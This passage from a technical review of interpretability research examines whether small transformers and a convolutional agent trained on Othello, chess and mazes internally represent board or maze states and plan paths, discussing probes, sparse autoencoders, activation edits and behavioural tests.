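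Annealed autoencoders performed better than standard autoencoders and about as well as gated ones, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Gated autoencoders need about 50% more computation per pass. Annealed autoencoders still performed worse than linear probes.

### Circuits built from dictionary features

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, used dictionaries to trace how one feature gives rise to another. Their Othello network was much smaller than Othello-GPT, with 6 layers, vectors of 128 numbers and about 1.2 million parameters. They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on the output of every attention layer and every MLP layer. The residual stream is the sum of these outputs, so the input to any component can be split into dictionary features from earlier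 components.

For attention, the split is almost exact arithmetic. If a head pays attention a to an earlier position where a feature with direction d has activation w, the feature contributes

a × w × (d V O)·e

to a later feature whose encoder weights are e. V and O are the head's two grids of weights, as before. MLP neurons are harder because they are nonlinear. A neuron in this network multiplies its input z by a gate that itself depends on z, and the researchers hold the gate at its actual value and divide up z alone. To check this approximation, they compared it with patching on 180 features, listing the five most important contributors by each method. The average overlap (shared contributors divided by all those listed) was 0.68, about what one gets when the two lists share four of their five entries.

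In one game, a layer 2 attention feature that describes six squares after move 8 was traced to contributions from moves 6, 7 and 8. The same player made move 6, and one head copied the "mine" label from it unchanged. The other player made move 7, and a different head changed the label on three discs from "mine" to "yours". At move 8, the network already represented the flip of the disc on C3. This agrees with the account of heads that copy colours forward and reverse the label on alternate moves.

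They then investigated where the network's information about C3 came from. Three features from the first attention layer identified the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8 and the player who had placed each. These discs lay on one line, and the layer 1 neurons combined the features like an "and" gate to detect a white-black-white pattern. Unlike L1N421 in Othello-GPT, this circuit uses disc colours. It can do so early because the colour of a newly played disc depends only on who played it. For a disc that has flipped several times, the network would need more than the identity of the player who placed it.

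He and colleagues say the dictionaries found every type of feature known from probing, including "mine", "yours", "empty" and "legal move". They don't say how many squares each type covers, so this doesn't contradict the figure of nine out of 180. They present the circuits as case studies of particular inputs. The three main contributors to the layer 2 feature supplied only a small part of its activation, though most of the other contributors had the same or similar meanings. About 75% of the features in each dictionary were almost never active, which the researchers attribute to a sparsity penalty that was probably too weak.

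Another researcher looked for circuits in a network trained on 6-by-6 Othello, with 8 layers and about 6 million parameters. He used labelled probes instead of a dictionary, but also probed for facts that are usually left out. Probes could read the *previous* board almost as well as the current one, as well as which discs the latest move had captured. A probe for the latest move helped explain one attention head in the third layer. If someone has played D5, the head attends to that move and writes that D5 is occupied. Otherwise, it attends to the start of the game and writes that D5 is empty. The direction for "D5 is empty" accounted for over half the variation in the head's output. It is unclear why the network needs this head, since an earlier layer had already recorded which squares were empty.

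### Features in a model of human chess players

The most recent of these feature studies, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), examines Maia-3, a transformer that predicts human players' moves. Maia-3 has one token for each square of the board, so a feature is active on a particular square and not just in a position as a whole. Because Maia-3 receives the pieces directly as input, finding them inside the network would prove little. The interesting features represent relations between pieces.

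The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder* on two middle layers of an earlier version of Maia-3. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP neurons' output from their input instead of reconstructing its own input. In this cross-layer version, features in the first layer also help predict the output of the second. The transcoder had 8,192 features and a mean squared error of 1.6% on standardised activations.

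To find out what the features meant, the researchers looked at the positions that activated each one most strongly. They did this for the first 20 features of each layer, a roughly random sample because the order is arbitrary. The descriptions include an enemy knight pinned by a bishop, an enemy king in danger of mate on its back rank, and a square from which a knight could give check. Of the 38 descriptions printed, six are "Not interpretable". Several others combine unrelated ideas, such as "Either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option".

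Strong examples can show what a feature responds to at its peak, but not which pins it misses or what it does at lower activations. A short program could have found every pinned knight in a set of games and measured both. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the earlier Maia-2, did use labels this way. It chose among dictionaries by how well the best single feature matched each of 93 chess concepts, because a low reconstruction loss does not show that a dictionary has captured anything about chess. Monroe and colleagues call their own interpretability results preliminary. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of Leela Chess Zero, says the same transcoder revealed tactical concepts, which is more than 38 hand-written descriptions can establish.

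### Why dictionaries fall short of probes

Some of the shortfall comes from poor training. Changing the weights and the layer raised the count from 9 to 33, and Karvonen and colleagues found that doubling the dictionary's size improved their board scores even when standard quality measures stayed the same. But better designs have brought little further progress. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same two scores, including a new one that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, and finds no significant difference.

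The choice of target explains more, because a probe learns from labels to detect exactly the fact it will be tested on, while an autoencoder is trained without those labels and need not divide the board the same way. In Othello, coverage of 0.52 alongside reconstruction of 0.95 is what one would expect if the information is present but spread over features for groups of squares. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) prefers autoencoders to probes on Othello-GPT, arguing that probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. Features that fail as labels for squares can still be useful. Cao and colleagues detected illegal moves somewhat better from the features of certain autoencoders than from the raw activations.

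Othello-GPT itself may also not store one square per feature. One researcher who trained autoencoders on the original network reported more single-square features in the middle layers and more combinations of neighbouring squares in the later ones, where the network needs information about which moves are legal. That fits the evidence that edits to the network's internal board stop working in the last layers. In the middle layers, though, adding the direction for a single square makes the network's predicted moves match the edited board almost perfectly, so the network can respond to squares one at a time. An autoencoder that doesn't find those directions therefore leaves out information the network can use.

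The sparsity penalty and the network's own organisation would both produce features for groups of squares, and measuring coverage or reconstruction can't show which is responsible. Othello is also a poor fit because sparse dictionaries are designed for cases where few facts are relevant at once, and every square always has some content. A dictionary with one feature per fact would need 64 active features in every position, or about 34 on average if it left empty squares unmarked. Editing could help to separate the two causes, since a combination that the network uses should work as a unit when researchers change it, but Davis and colleagues got poor results when they edited chess positions with autoencoder directions.

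## Behavioural tests of whether the game was learned

Behavioural tests use only a network's predictions. They can show whether the network plays as if it has a stored board, even in games unlike those it trained on, but they can't locate a stored board.

### Legal moves and a missing opening

The simplest test is whether the network's top prediction is a legal move. Li and colleagues checked this at every step of games held out from training. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained one.

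To rule out memorisation as the explanation, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games, none of which opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%. They don't specify whether every test game opened with C5. If only a quarter did, the error rate on those games was at most 4 × 0.02% = 0.08%, even if all the errors occurred in them.

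Some of the test boards may still have occurred in the network's training games, because different move orders can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so it could benefit from this overlap only by treating different move sequences as equivalent, which is much of what a board representation does. The test therefore rules out memorised sequences, but not shortcuts that usually find a legal move without tracking the whole board.

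### Same board, different board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the legality of single moves is a weak test. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

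They therefore compare whole continuations of a game. By a classic result in the theory of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two truly different states always differ in some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be many moves long. This suggests two tests:

- *Compression*: after two move orders that lead to the same board, the network should accept the same continuations.
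- *Distinction*: after sequences that lead to different boards, it should accept the continuations that are legal on one board and reject them on the other.

A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. Three short games show how the tests work:

| Moves so far | Black discs | White discs | White's legal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5, F6, E6 | D5, E4, E5, E6, F5 | D4, F6 | D6, F4 |
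| E6, F6, F5 | D5, E4, E5, E6, F5 | D4, F6 | D6, F4 |
| F5, F6, F7 | D5, E4, F5, F6, F7 | D4, E5 | C5, D6, E3, F4, G5, G7 |

The first two games reach the same board, so a network that accepted G5 after one and rejected it after the other would fail the compression test. The third game reaches a different board, where G5 is legal, so a network that passes the distinction test accepts G5 there and rejects it after the first game.

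In the other direction, a single move can't distinguish the boards, because both replies to the first game are also legal after the third, but a sequence of two moves can. If White plays D6 on the first board, Black can legally answer C7, because the diagonal C7–D6–E5 ends in a black disc. On the third board, C7 is illegal after D6 because E5 is white and the square beyond it is empty.

For distinction, *recall* is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces, and *precision* is the share of the network's differences that are real. For compression there should be no differences at all, so a pair of sequences scores 1 if none turns up and 0 otherwise. Vafa and colleagues tested the networks that Li and colleagues had trained:

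| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-game network's compression score is impressive because the researchers sampled 30 continuations to the end of the game for each pair, and a single discrepancy gave that pair a score of zero. But the boards were less varied. Each had to occur in at least two of 1,000 random games, so nearly all must have come from the opening.

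The championship network's score of zero overstates its failure. Strong players rarely choose poor moves, so a network that imitates them will give many legal moves a probability near 1%. If a move gets 1.1% after one move order and 0.9% after the other, the pair fails. The random-game network avoids this problem because it spreads probability evenly over the legal moves, which usually puts each of them well above 1%. The order of human moves can also reveal something about the players, such as their skill, so even a perfect predictor of human play might make different predictions after two move orders that reach the same board.

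### Replacing some of the moves

Another experiment avoids both objections because it tests only whether the network's top choices are legal. The network plays whole games by itself, choosing its top prediction at each step. With a fixed probability at each step, the researchers replace that choice with either a random legal move or the legal move the network ranked lowest. The table gives the percentage of games in which every move was legal.

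| Chance of replacing each move | Championship, random replacement | Championship, lowest-ranked replacement | Random-game, random replacement | Random-game, lowest-ranked replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 66 | 70 | 99 | 98 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 97 | 99 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 97 | 96 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 99 | 97 |

The championship network does badly even in the second row, where each of the 60 moves has a 1% chance of being replaced. In every 100 games, about 55 (0.99⁶⁰) contain no replacement. If the network played all of those legally, as the first row suggests, it completed only about 11 of the other 45 legally. A single unexpected move was usually enough to cause an illegal one later.

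Its perfect score without replacements is also a little misleading. If errors were independent, an error rate of 5.17% per move would leave only about 4% of 60-move games entirely legal. The network presumably does better in its own games because its preferred moves lead to familiar positions. If a network always plays its top choice from the same start, it repeats the same game, so the perfect score may reflect very few distinct games.

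Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks trained on random data recover more of the underlying structure than networks trained on real games. Cao and colleagues suggest that the championship network is probably memorising the statistics of familiar sequences. Both may be right about this network, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the random dataset covered more unusual positions and also contained about 180 times as many games. Karvonen's chess networks, trained on 16 million human games, chose legal moves at least 99.8% of the time. This suggests that quantity matters, but it doesn't show how those networks would perform with replaced moves.

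Two-layer probes could read the board from the championship network with an error of 9.4%, so the network holds at least some information about the board. Even a more accurate probe would not have guaranteed coherent behaviour. In the same study, a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. The transformer scored 100% on compression when the test compared only the next turn after two routes to the same state, but 50% when it compared longer continuations.

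### Learning new tasks

A network that has learned about the board might be expected to use that knowledge when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on their own networks. One was a 12-layer transformer trained on 20 million Othello games, whose top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time.

The researchers invented 100 tasks, each of which gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, regardless of the moves that led to it. For each task, they trained a fresh copy of the network on 100 examples and recorded the labels it gave to other move sequences. If the network learns in terms of boards, sequences that reach the same board should get the same label in every task, and sequences that reach different boards should get the same label only by chance. On both measures, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

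| Transformer's score | Without Othello training | With Othello training |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the same board alike | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Labels different boards independently | 0.843 | 0.624 |

Othello training made no difference to the first score and lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the trained network was grouping boards by their legal moves. The second score was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. Four other architectures showed the same pattern. They also trained networks to output the full board. When the output board was wrong, its legal moves often still matched those of the true board.

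This is good evidence that the trained transformer doesn't automatically treat the board as the unit for new learning, but weaker evidence that it doesn't represent the board. The labels are arbitrary, so two boards that differ by one disc can have unrelated labels, whereas a network that stores the contents of each square will tend to give similar boards similar answers. That tendency would lower the second score even if the network stored every square correctly. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more alike in general, which could explain part of the gap between 0.458 and 0.625. Similarity between different boards would not explain the first score, which comes from identical boards.

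The choice of layer may matter too. Edits to the network's representation of the board stop working in the last layers, so a new task learned from the final layer might start from information about moves rather than the board.

The same study contains evidence that Othello training does help with questions about the board:

| Question about the current board | Transformer without Othello training | With Othello training |
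|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% correct | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The legal moves alone don't determine these answers, so the network must have learned something else that is useful for finding them.

Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores on the arbitrary tasks did better on these questions, but their published scores show the opposite. They divide each network's first score by one minus its second and report this ratio's correlations without a sign. For accuracy on the edge question, they report a correlation of 0.960, but recalculating it from the published scores of all ten networks gives −0.96, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. One untrained recurrent network strongly influences this result, with a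 ratio of about 23 compared with 1.4 to 4.5 for the others. The Othello data therefore give little support to the claim that the test predicts success on new tasks.

### How much probability goes to illegal moves

A network's top choice can be legal even if the network gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues measured that probability in the Othello-GPT trained on random games and sorted the illegal moves by which of the three legality conditions they broke (empty square, flanking or turn).

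They let the network play 1,000 games, drawing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities. In 115 of them it made at least one illegal move. Their main text presents the figure of 7.1% for move 58 as the probability of an illegal move at that step alone, but the formula in their appendix adds up the risk over the game so far:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability on illegal squares at step t. If the risk were the same at each of 56 steps, a total of 7.1% would mean about 0.13% per step. The total is lower than the 11.5% of games that actually went wrong, partly because a game leaves the average after its first illegal move. The calculation also omits positions where a player must pass.

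This is compatible with an illegal top choice in only 0.01% of positions. Suppose that ten legal moves share 99.87% of the probability and the other 50 squares share 0.13%. Each legal move gets almost 10%, so the top choice is legal, but a random draw will land on an illegal square about once in 770 moves. Even if illegal squares had 7.1% of the probability at a single move, the top choice could still be legal, since two legal moves could receive 46.45% each. One would expect a network that combines many imperfect local rules to give illegal moves a little probability, though Cao and colleagues did not trace the illegal moves to particular neurons.

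They also tried to detect an illegal move from the network's activations. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one and measured how far the residual stream vector z moved from one position to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖.

A detector compared this distance, adjusted for move number, over the four steps from the suspect move onwards with the four steps before it. Illegal moves tended to produce unusually short steps. The detector had an AUROC of about 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. It did better on moves that flank nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Using the distance between sparse autoencoder feature activations instead raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 with the best of eight autoencoders.

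The detector's main advantage is that it needs no labelled violations. A linear probe trained on labels scored 0.94, so step length misses much of the available information about legality. At its best threshold, the detector using the residual stream caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 were illegal, only about one alarm in 240 would be correct. The researchers inserted the violations themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would catch the network's own mistakes.

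### What one may conclude about "world models"

These tests reflect different definitions of "world model". Under Chawla and colleagues' definition, a network has a world model if one can reconstruct the state from its activations. Vafa and colleagues' 2024 definition is behavioural and requires the network to accept exactly the sequences that the rules allow. Their 2025 test measures whether the network also learns new tasks in terms of the state. A network can satisfy the first definition and fail the second, as the Manhattan network did.

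*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) argues that a system can have and use a representation without being able to acquire another. In its thought experiment, two programs have the same map of six places and the same correct method for finding routes. Both then receive a full report of the connections between six places in another environment. One program draws a new map, while the other keeps its old one. No set of questions about the original map could have revealed this difference.

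Wu applies this argument to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that language models build world models, and connected this to a qualified kind of understanding. Wu accepts the claim if it means that Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it to predict moves, which the editing experiments support. Those experiments don't show that the finished network could infer the rules of another game from examples, choose informative moves to test or remember what it had learned. Training produced the board representation, so its existence is evidence about the training process, which the finished network can no longer use.

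On Wu's account, poor scores on new tasks would not negate the evidence that a network uses its internal board to predict moves. But the argument shows only that using representations and acquiring them are separate abilities, and that a network can have one without the other. Whether a given network does has to be tested, and the improvement on questions about disc counts suggests that what the transformer learned from Othello is of some use on other tasks.

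The route-finding method in Wu's example is known, so one can prove that it will answer questions nobody has asked. No one has a comparable account of how Othello-GPT computes the board, so confidence that it will handle an untested sequence has to come from the sequences researchers have tried. A successful edit in one position doesn't establish that the model will play coherently in every other.

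The behavioural evidence that the random-game network learned the rules is strong. It kept playing legally even when half of its moves were replaced by those to which it assigned the lowest probability. The championship network's failures don't weaken this result, because the two networks share an architecture but have different weights, learned from different games. But those failures make it unsafe to assume that another network has learned the rules just because it rarely makes an illegal move in familiar games.

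## Mazes: stored connections and the question of search

Othello-GPT only has to find legal moves on the current board, but a maze-solving network has to choose a first step that leads to a goal many steps away, so storing the maze is only part of its task. Researchers have good evidence that transformers store the maze, but they know much less about how these networks find a path.

### A maze as a list of connections

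*A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes software that writes mazes as text for transformers. Each cell has its own token. The text lists every pair of connected cells in random order, then gives the start, the goal and the shortest path between them. Each connection takes four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. The table shows a 3-by-3 maze in this form, with cells named by row and column, counting from 0.

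| Part of the text | Content |
|---|---|
| Connections | (2,0)–(1,0); (0,1)–(0,2); (2,1)–(1,1); (0,0)–(0,1); (1,2)–(2,2); (0,0)–(1,0); (0,2)–(1,2); (2,0)–(2,1); |
| Start | (0,0) |
| Goal | (1,1) |
| Path | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,1) |

At test time, the network receives everything up to the marker that opens the path, then has to write the path one cell at a time. The first cell repeats the start. For the second, it has to choose between going down to (1,0) and right to (0,1). Both cells are next to the goal but separated from it by a wall, so a rule of stepping towards the goal doesn't help it choose. The passage down reaches the goal after three more steps, while the passage to the right continues to a dead end at (2,2).

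Replacing the connection (2,1)–(1,1) with (1,2)–(1,1) changes the correct first step from down to right, although nothing near the start has changed. To choose the correct first step in both versions, a network has to use information about connections several steps away.

This maze is a tree, meaning it has no loops and exactly one route between any two cells. Most mazes in these studies are trees.

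### The whole maze in one vector

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues studied two networks. The larger had 12 layers and about 9.6 million parameters, and learned from mazes with forks. The smaller had 6 layers and about 1.2 million parameters, and learned only from corridors without forks.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each side of every cell to predict whether there was a wall. Every probe read the residual stream at the same token, the marker that opens the path. In the larger network, the probes were most accurate at the second layer, where they reconstructed most of the maze from a single vector of 256 numbers, with an average accuracy above 90%.

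Some of that accuracy is easy to get, because the outer walls are always there. A 6-by-6 tree maze has 144 cell sides, of which 24 are on the outside. The other 120 are the two sides of 60 possible connections, 35 of which are open. Answering "wall" on the outside and "open" everywhere else would therefore be right for 24 + 70 = 94 sides, or 65%. The probes did much better. But the task is less demanding than tracking an Othello board, because the input explicitly lists every connection and none of them ever change, so the network only has to collect them in one place.

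During training, the larger network's probe accuracy rose fastest in the same periods as its ability to solve new mazes. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this suggestive but incomplete evidence that the network uses the representation. They did not edit the activations to test this. They also trained many other networks, and the very best had a linear representation of the maze, but probes found none in some others that solved mazes well.

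The smaller network never developed a clear linear representation of the maze, but a head in layer 5 attended mostly to cells one step away through the maze, and much less to cells that were close on the grid but behind a wall. The researchers found this *adjacency head*, as they named it, by measuring how strongly each head's output pushed the prediction towards the correct next cell. Such a head could keep a path inside a corridor, though they didn't ablate it to check. It would be little help at a fork, such as the start of the 3-by-3 maze, where it should attend to both (0,1) and (1,0) and something else would have to choose between them.

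### How heads gather each connection

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) traced how a network assembles its connections. They examined two 6-layer transformers with about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The models differed mainly in how they encoded a token's place in the sequence. The first learned a separate vector for every position, while the second used rotary encoding, in which attention depends on the distance between tokens.

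In both networks, heads in the first layer attend from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places earlier, which are the two cells of the connection that has just ended. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, connected cells always have opposite colours. In the learned-position network, one head mostly copies cells of one colour and two others mostly copy cells of the other, so together they write both ends of the connection to the semicolon.

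The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after this layer, and used decision trees to find which features indicated a given connection. The rotary network had one feature per connection. The learned-position network used two features for each connection, one that was active for connections in general and one specific to that connection. A second autoencoder trained on the learned-position network showed the same arrangement.

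These features matched the attention-based account. In the learned-position network, the directions that the heads write agreed closely with the dictionary's directions once the researchers had subtracted part of the general feature, choosing the amount that gave the best match. When they also replaced a head's output at a semicolon with its average over mazes without that connection, the expected features changed.

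Dictionaries worked much better on mazes than on Othello, where few features stood for a single square. A likely reason is that each semicolon represents only one connection instead of a whole board.

### Adding a connection and removing one

Spies and colleagues tested whether later layers use these features by editing them and checking whether the path changed to match. They added a connection by switching on its feature at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the maze has no semicolon of its own. They removed a connection by setting its feature to zero.

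In the 3-by-3 maze, adding (0,1)–(1,1) should make the network go right and reach the goal in two steps. To test removal, the input must contain an extra connection, such as that shortcut, because deleting a connection on the only route would leave no solution. The edited network should then behave as if the extra connection were absent. The researchers tried 200 examples for each connection and counted only mazes that the network had solved before the edit.

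Adding a connection worked better than removing one. In the learned-position network, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did. But the removals failed for a reason unrelated to the features. The extra connection in those mazes made the input longer than any the network had trained on. The network had no trained vectors for the new positions, so it couldn't solve those mazes even before the intervention. Only the rotary network gave a fair comparison, so the evidence that adding works better comes from that network alone.

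Adding connections by editing features sometimes worked in the learned-position network, which is odd because the network fails when the same extra connection arrives as tokens. An edited feature takes up no additional positions. The later layers can evidently sometimes handle more connections than the network can process as tokens.

Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Adding a connection may also be a stronger edit than removing one. An addition writes the feature at every semicolon, at the highest value the researchers had observed for it. A removal clears the feature only from the semicolon where it was active, and the tokens for both cells remain in the sequence, where later heads could read them again. Othello-GPT likewise restored a disc's original colour after an edit at one layer.

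The successful edits show that the stored connections influence the path, but not how the network uses those connections to produce a path. A network that compared routes would take a new shortcut to the goal, but so would one that only tended to follow open passages towards it.

### Working backwards from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, traced that missing step for the related task of finding the path from the root of a tree to one of its leaves. Each tree had 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The network had 6 layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. It received the edges in random order, each written as parent then child, and found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

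The hard part is that a node can have two children, and nothing about the node itself reveals which one leads to the goal. Going the other way is easy because every node has only one parent. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a theoretical study of the same task, accordingly treats the path from goal to root as something the network must find first and then reverse. The trained network also worked backwards:

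1. The head in the first layer copies each parent to the position of its child, so that one position holds the whole edge.
2. The network copies the goal to the last position in the sequence, where it will predict the next node.
3. In each later layer, the head looks up the edge that ends at the node reached so far, and copies that node's parent to the last position.

Suppose the route is P → A → B → G and the network is at P. After the first layer, the last position holds G. The second layer adds B, and the third adds A. The parent of A is P, so A is the next step. Each layer after the first climbs one edge, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, or five for this six-layer network.

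Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with *causal scrubbing*. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

For longer paths, the last position still traces back from the goal, while other positions whose own content is no longer needed trace back from other nodes. The final layers then join these partial paths. If the last position holds G, C and B, and another holds B, E and A, the network can jump from B to A. Disrupting these other positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. As a fallback, the network also favours children of the current node that are not leaves, which avoids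 some immediate dead ends but doesn't find the route.

This network has a plan, because the later nodes it represents determine its next step, but it doesn't have to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) makes the general point that a tree structure largely removes the need for genuine search when finding paths. A maze written as text is harder in one respect, even when it is a tree, because its connections have no direction, so a path traced back from the goal can also reach a fork. The detailed analysis by Brinkmann and colleagues covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network trained on shuffled lists.

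A different training task produced something closer to search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), small transformers had to find the next step in directed graphs with many branches. According to that analysis, the network stores a set of reachable nodes for every node in parallel. Each layer merges these sets, so if node 1's set contains node 3 and node 3's set contains node 5, the layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. The distance covered can grow exponentially with the number of layers, instead of by one step per layer. But the networks learned this reliably only from examples designed to make shortcuts useless. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help.

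### A test that found no path planning

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for path planning in a transformer that had to learn each new environment from a record of past exploration, without any change to its weights, a setup called in-context reinforcement learning. Each memory token recorded one step: the starting state, action, resulting state and any reward. After reading these memories, the 3-layer network received a current state and had to choose the best action. It learned either open 5-by-5 grids or tree mazes, and the test maze had 127 states.

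Fang and Rajan reasoned that a network planning a path at the moment of decision would have to retrieve the states between its position and the goal. They estimated how much each memory contributed to the chosen action, and found that memories near the current state and near the goal mattered, while those in between had little or no influence. When they blocked attention from the current state to memories of the intermediate states, the network still chose correctly. The network also didn't appear to follow a learned estimate of future reward, because in the tree maze such an estimate was readable only within two or three steps of the reward.

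In the open grids, the network does not seem to use a route. It computes the angle from its position to the goal and moves in that direction, which is enough when there are no walls.

The tree maze complicates the negative result. Turning left or right is the best action only in the six states on the path from the root to the reward. Everywhere else, the best action is to go back towards the root. Linear probes could decode from a memory token whether its step lay on that path. Their accuracy improved first for memories close to the reward and for those farthest from it, and in later layers for those in between. Fang and Rajan infer that the memory tokens pass this information backwards from the reward, linking steps together. The model's choice of action was unaffected when they let the final layer attend only to memories of the current state, but it got worse when they allowed only memories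 off the path.

The network may therefore have worked out a plan before it acted and stored the plan in its memories. The experiments are good evidence that the network doesn't retrieve the path at the moment of decision, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't plan at all. The suggested method resembles the backward tracing in Brinkmann and colleagues' network, though the evidence for the suggested method's individual steps is correlational.

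### Moving the goal inside a convolutional agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied an agent that receives the maze as an image. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, each of which applies the same small filters at every location in its input. Other researchers had trained the agent by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right 5-by-5 region during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

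About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They copied these channels from one maze into another and checked the agent's preferred action at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The action changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

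They could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The agent then often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step towards the target. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 for an edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. These are per-step figures rather than chances of reaching the target. At a constant 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a detour only about 1% of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers did not identify.

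The edited channels represent where the goal is, but the experiment does not show that they contain a route. Moving the goal would redirect an agent that compares routes, but also one that has learned which turn usually brings it closer. The agent's choice between cheese and corner hints at the second kind of rule, because the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict that choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. Later layers must somehow combine the goal with the walls, but the study did not trace how.

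### What decides the turn at a fork

Neither study of maze transformers traced how the network picks a branch. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' larger network seems to have most difficulty with these choices. In 6-by-6 tree mazes, it chose the correct first step 86.7% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the next step from a random point on the path, where it often only has to continue along a corridor. Its complete paths reached the goal in 99.2% of mazes but avoided crossing walls in only 84.0%, so in at least 15% of mazes it reached the goal by passing through a wall, sometimes after running into a dead end. A network that reliably worked out the route before its first step would not do this so often. The networks of Spies and colleagues solved more mazes and may use a better method.

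The goal comes after the list of connections, and these transformers cannot attend to later tokens, so no semicolon in the list can hold a route traced back from the goal. The network could still join connections into longer pieces at positions in the list, but it would have to find the rest of the route at the few tokens from the goal onwards. Tracing one connection per layer would not be enough at those tokens, because a six-layer network that uses its first layer to gather connections could trace only five, and a route through a 6-by-6 maze can be much longer.

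Having few layers need not prevent a transformer from using a better method. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can determine which nodes are connected as long as no two connected nodes are more than 3^L steps apart. For six layers that is 729 steps, far more than a 7-by-7 maze could require. In their analysis, the network learns this algorithm from training graphs within the limit, but graphs beyond it push the network toward a shortcut based on how many connections each node has.

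A network might also choose correctly without representing any route. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to 10 nodes and found no evidence of standard step-by-step algorithms. The first layer gives each connection a vector, and connections close together in the graph tend to get similar vectors. In the second layer, one head attends to the connections at the current node and another to those at the goal. The researchers propose that the network compares these vectors and follows the connection at the current node that is closest to one at the goal. A program that followed this rule found a shortest path 99.32% of the time, compared with 99.42% for the network, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that they use the same method.

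In the 3-by-3 maze, the rule gives the correct answer. The connection from the start down to (1,0) is three connections away from the goal's connection, (2,1)–(1,1). The connection to the right of the start is four away, because the path from there to the goal goes back through the start. A network with accurate distances like these would move down without representing the cells in between.

Solving a maze probably takes more than local information. *One Model, Two Roles* (2026) reports that a maze-solving recurrent transformer fully solved only 1.6% of mazes when attention in one of its two roles was restricted to the 5-by-5 window around each cell. This doesn't show which method the network uses, since wide attention is compatible with backward tracing, joining sets of reachable cells, and learned distances.

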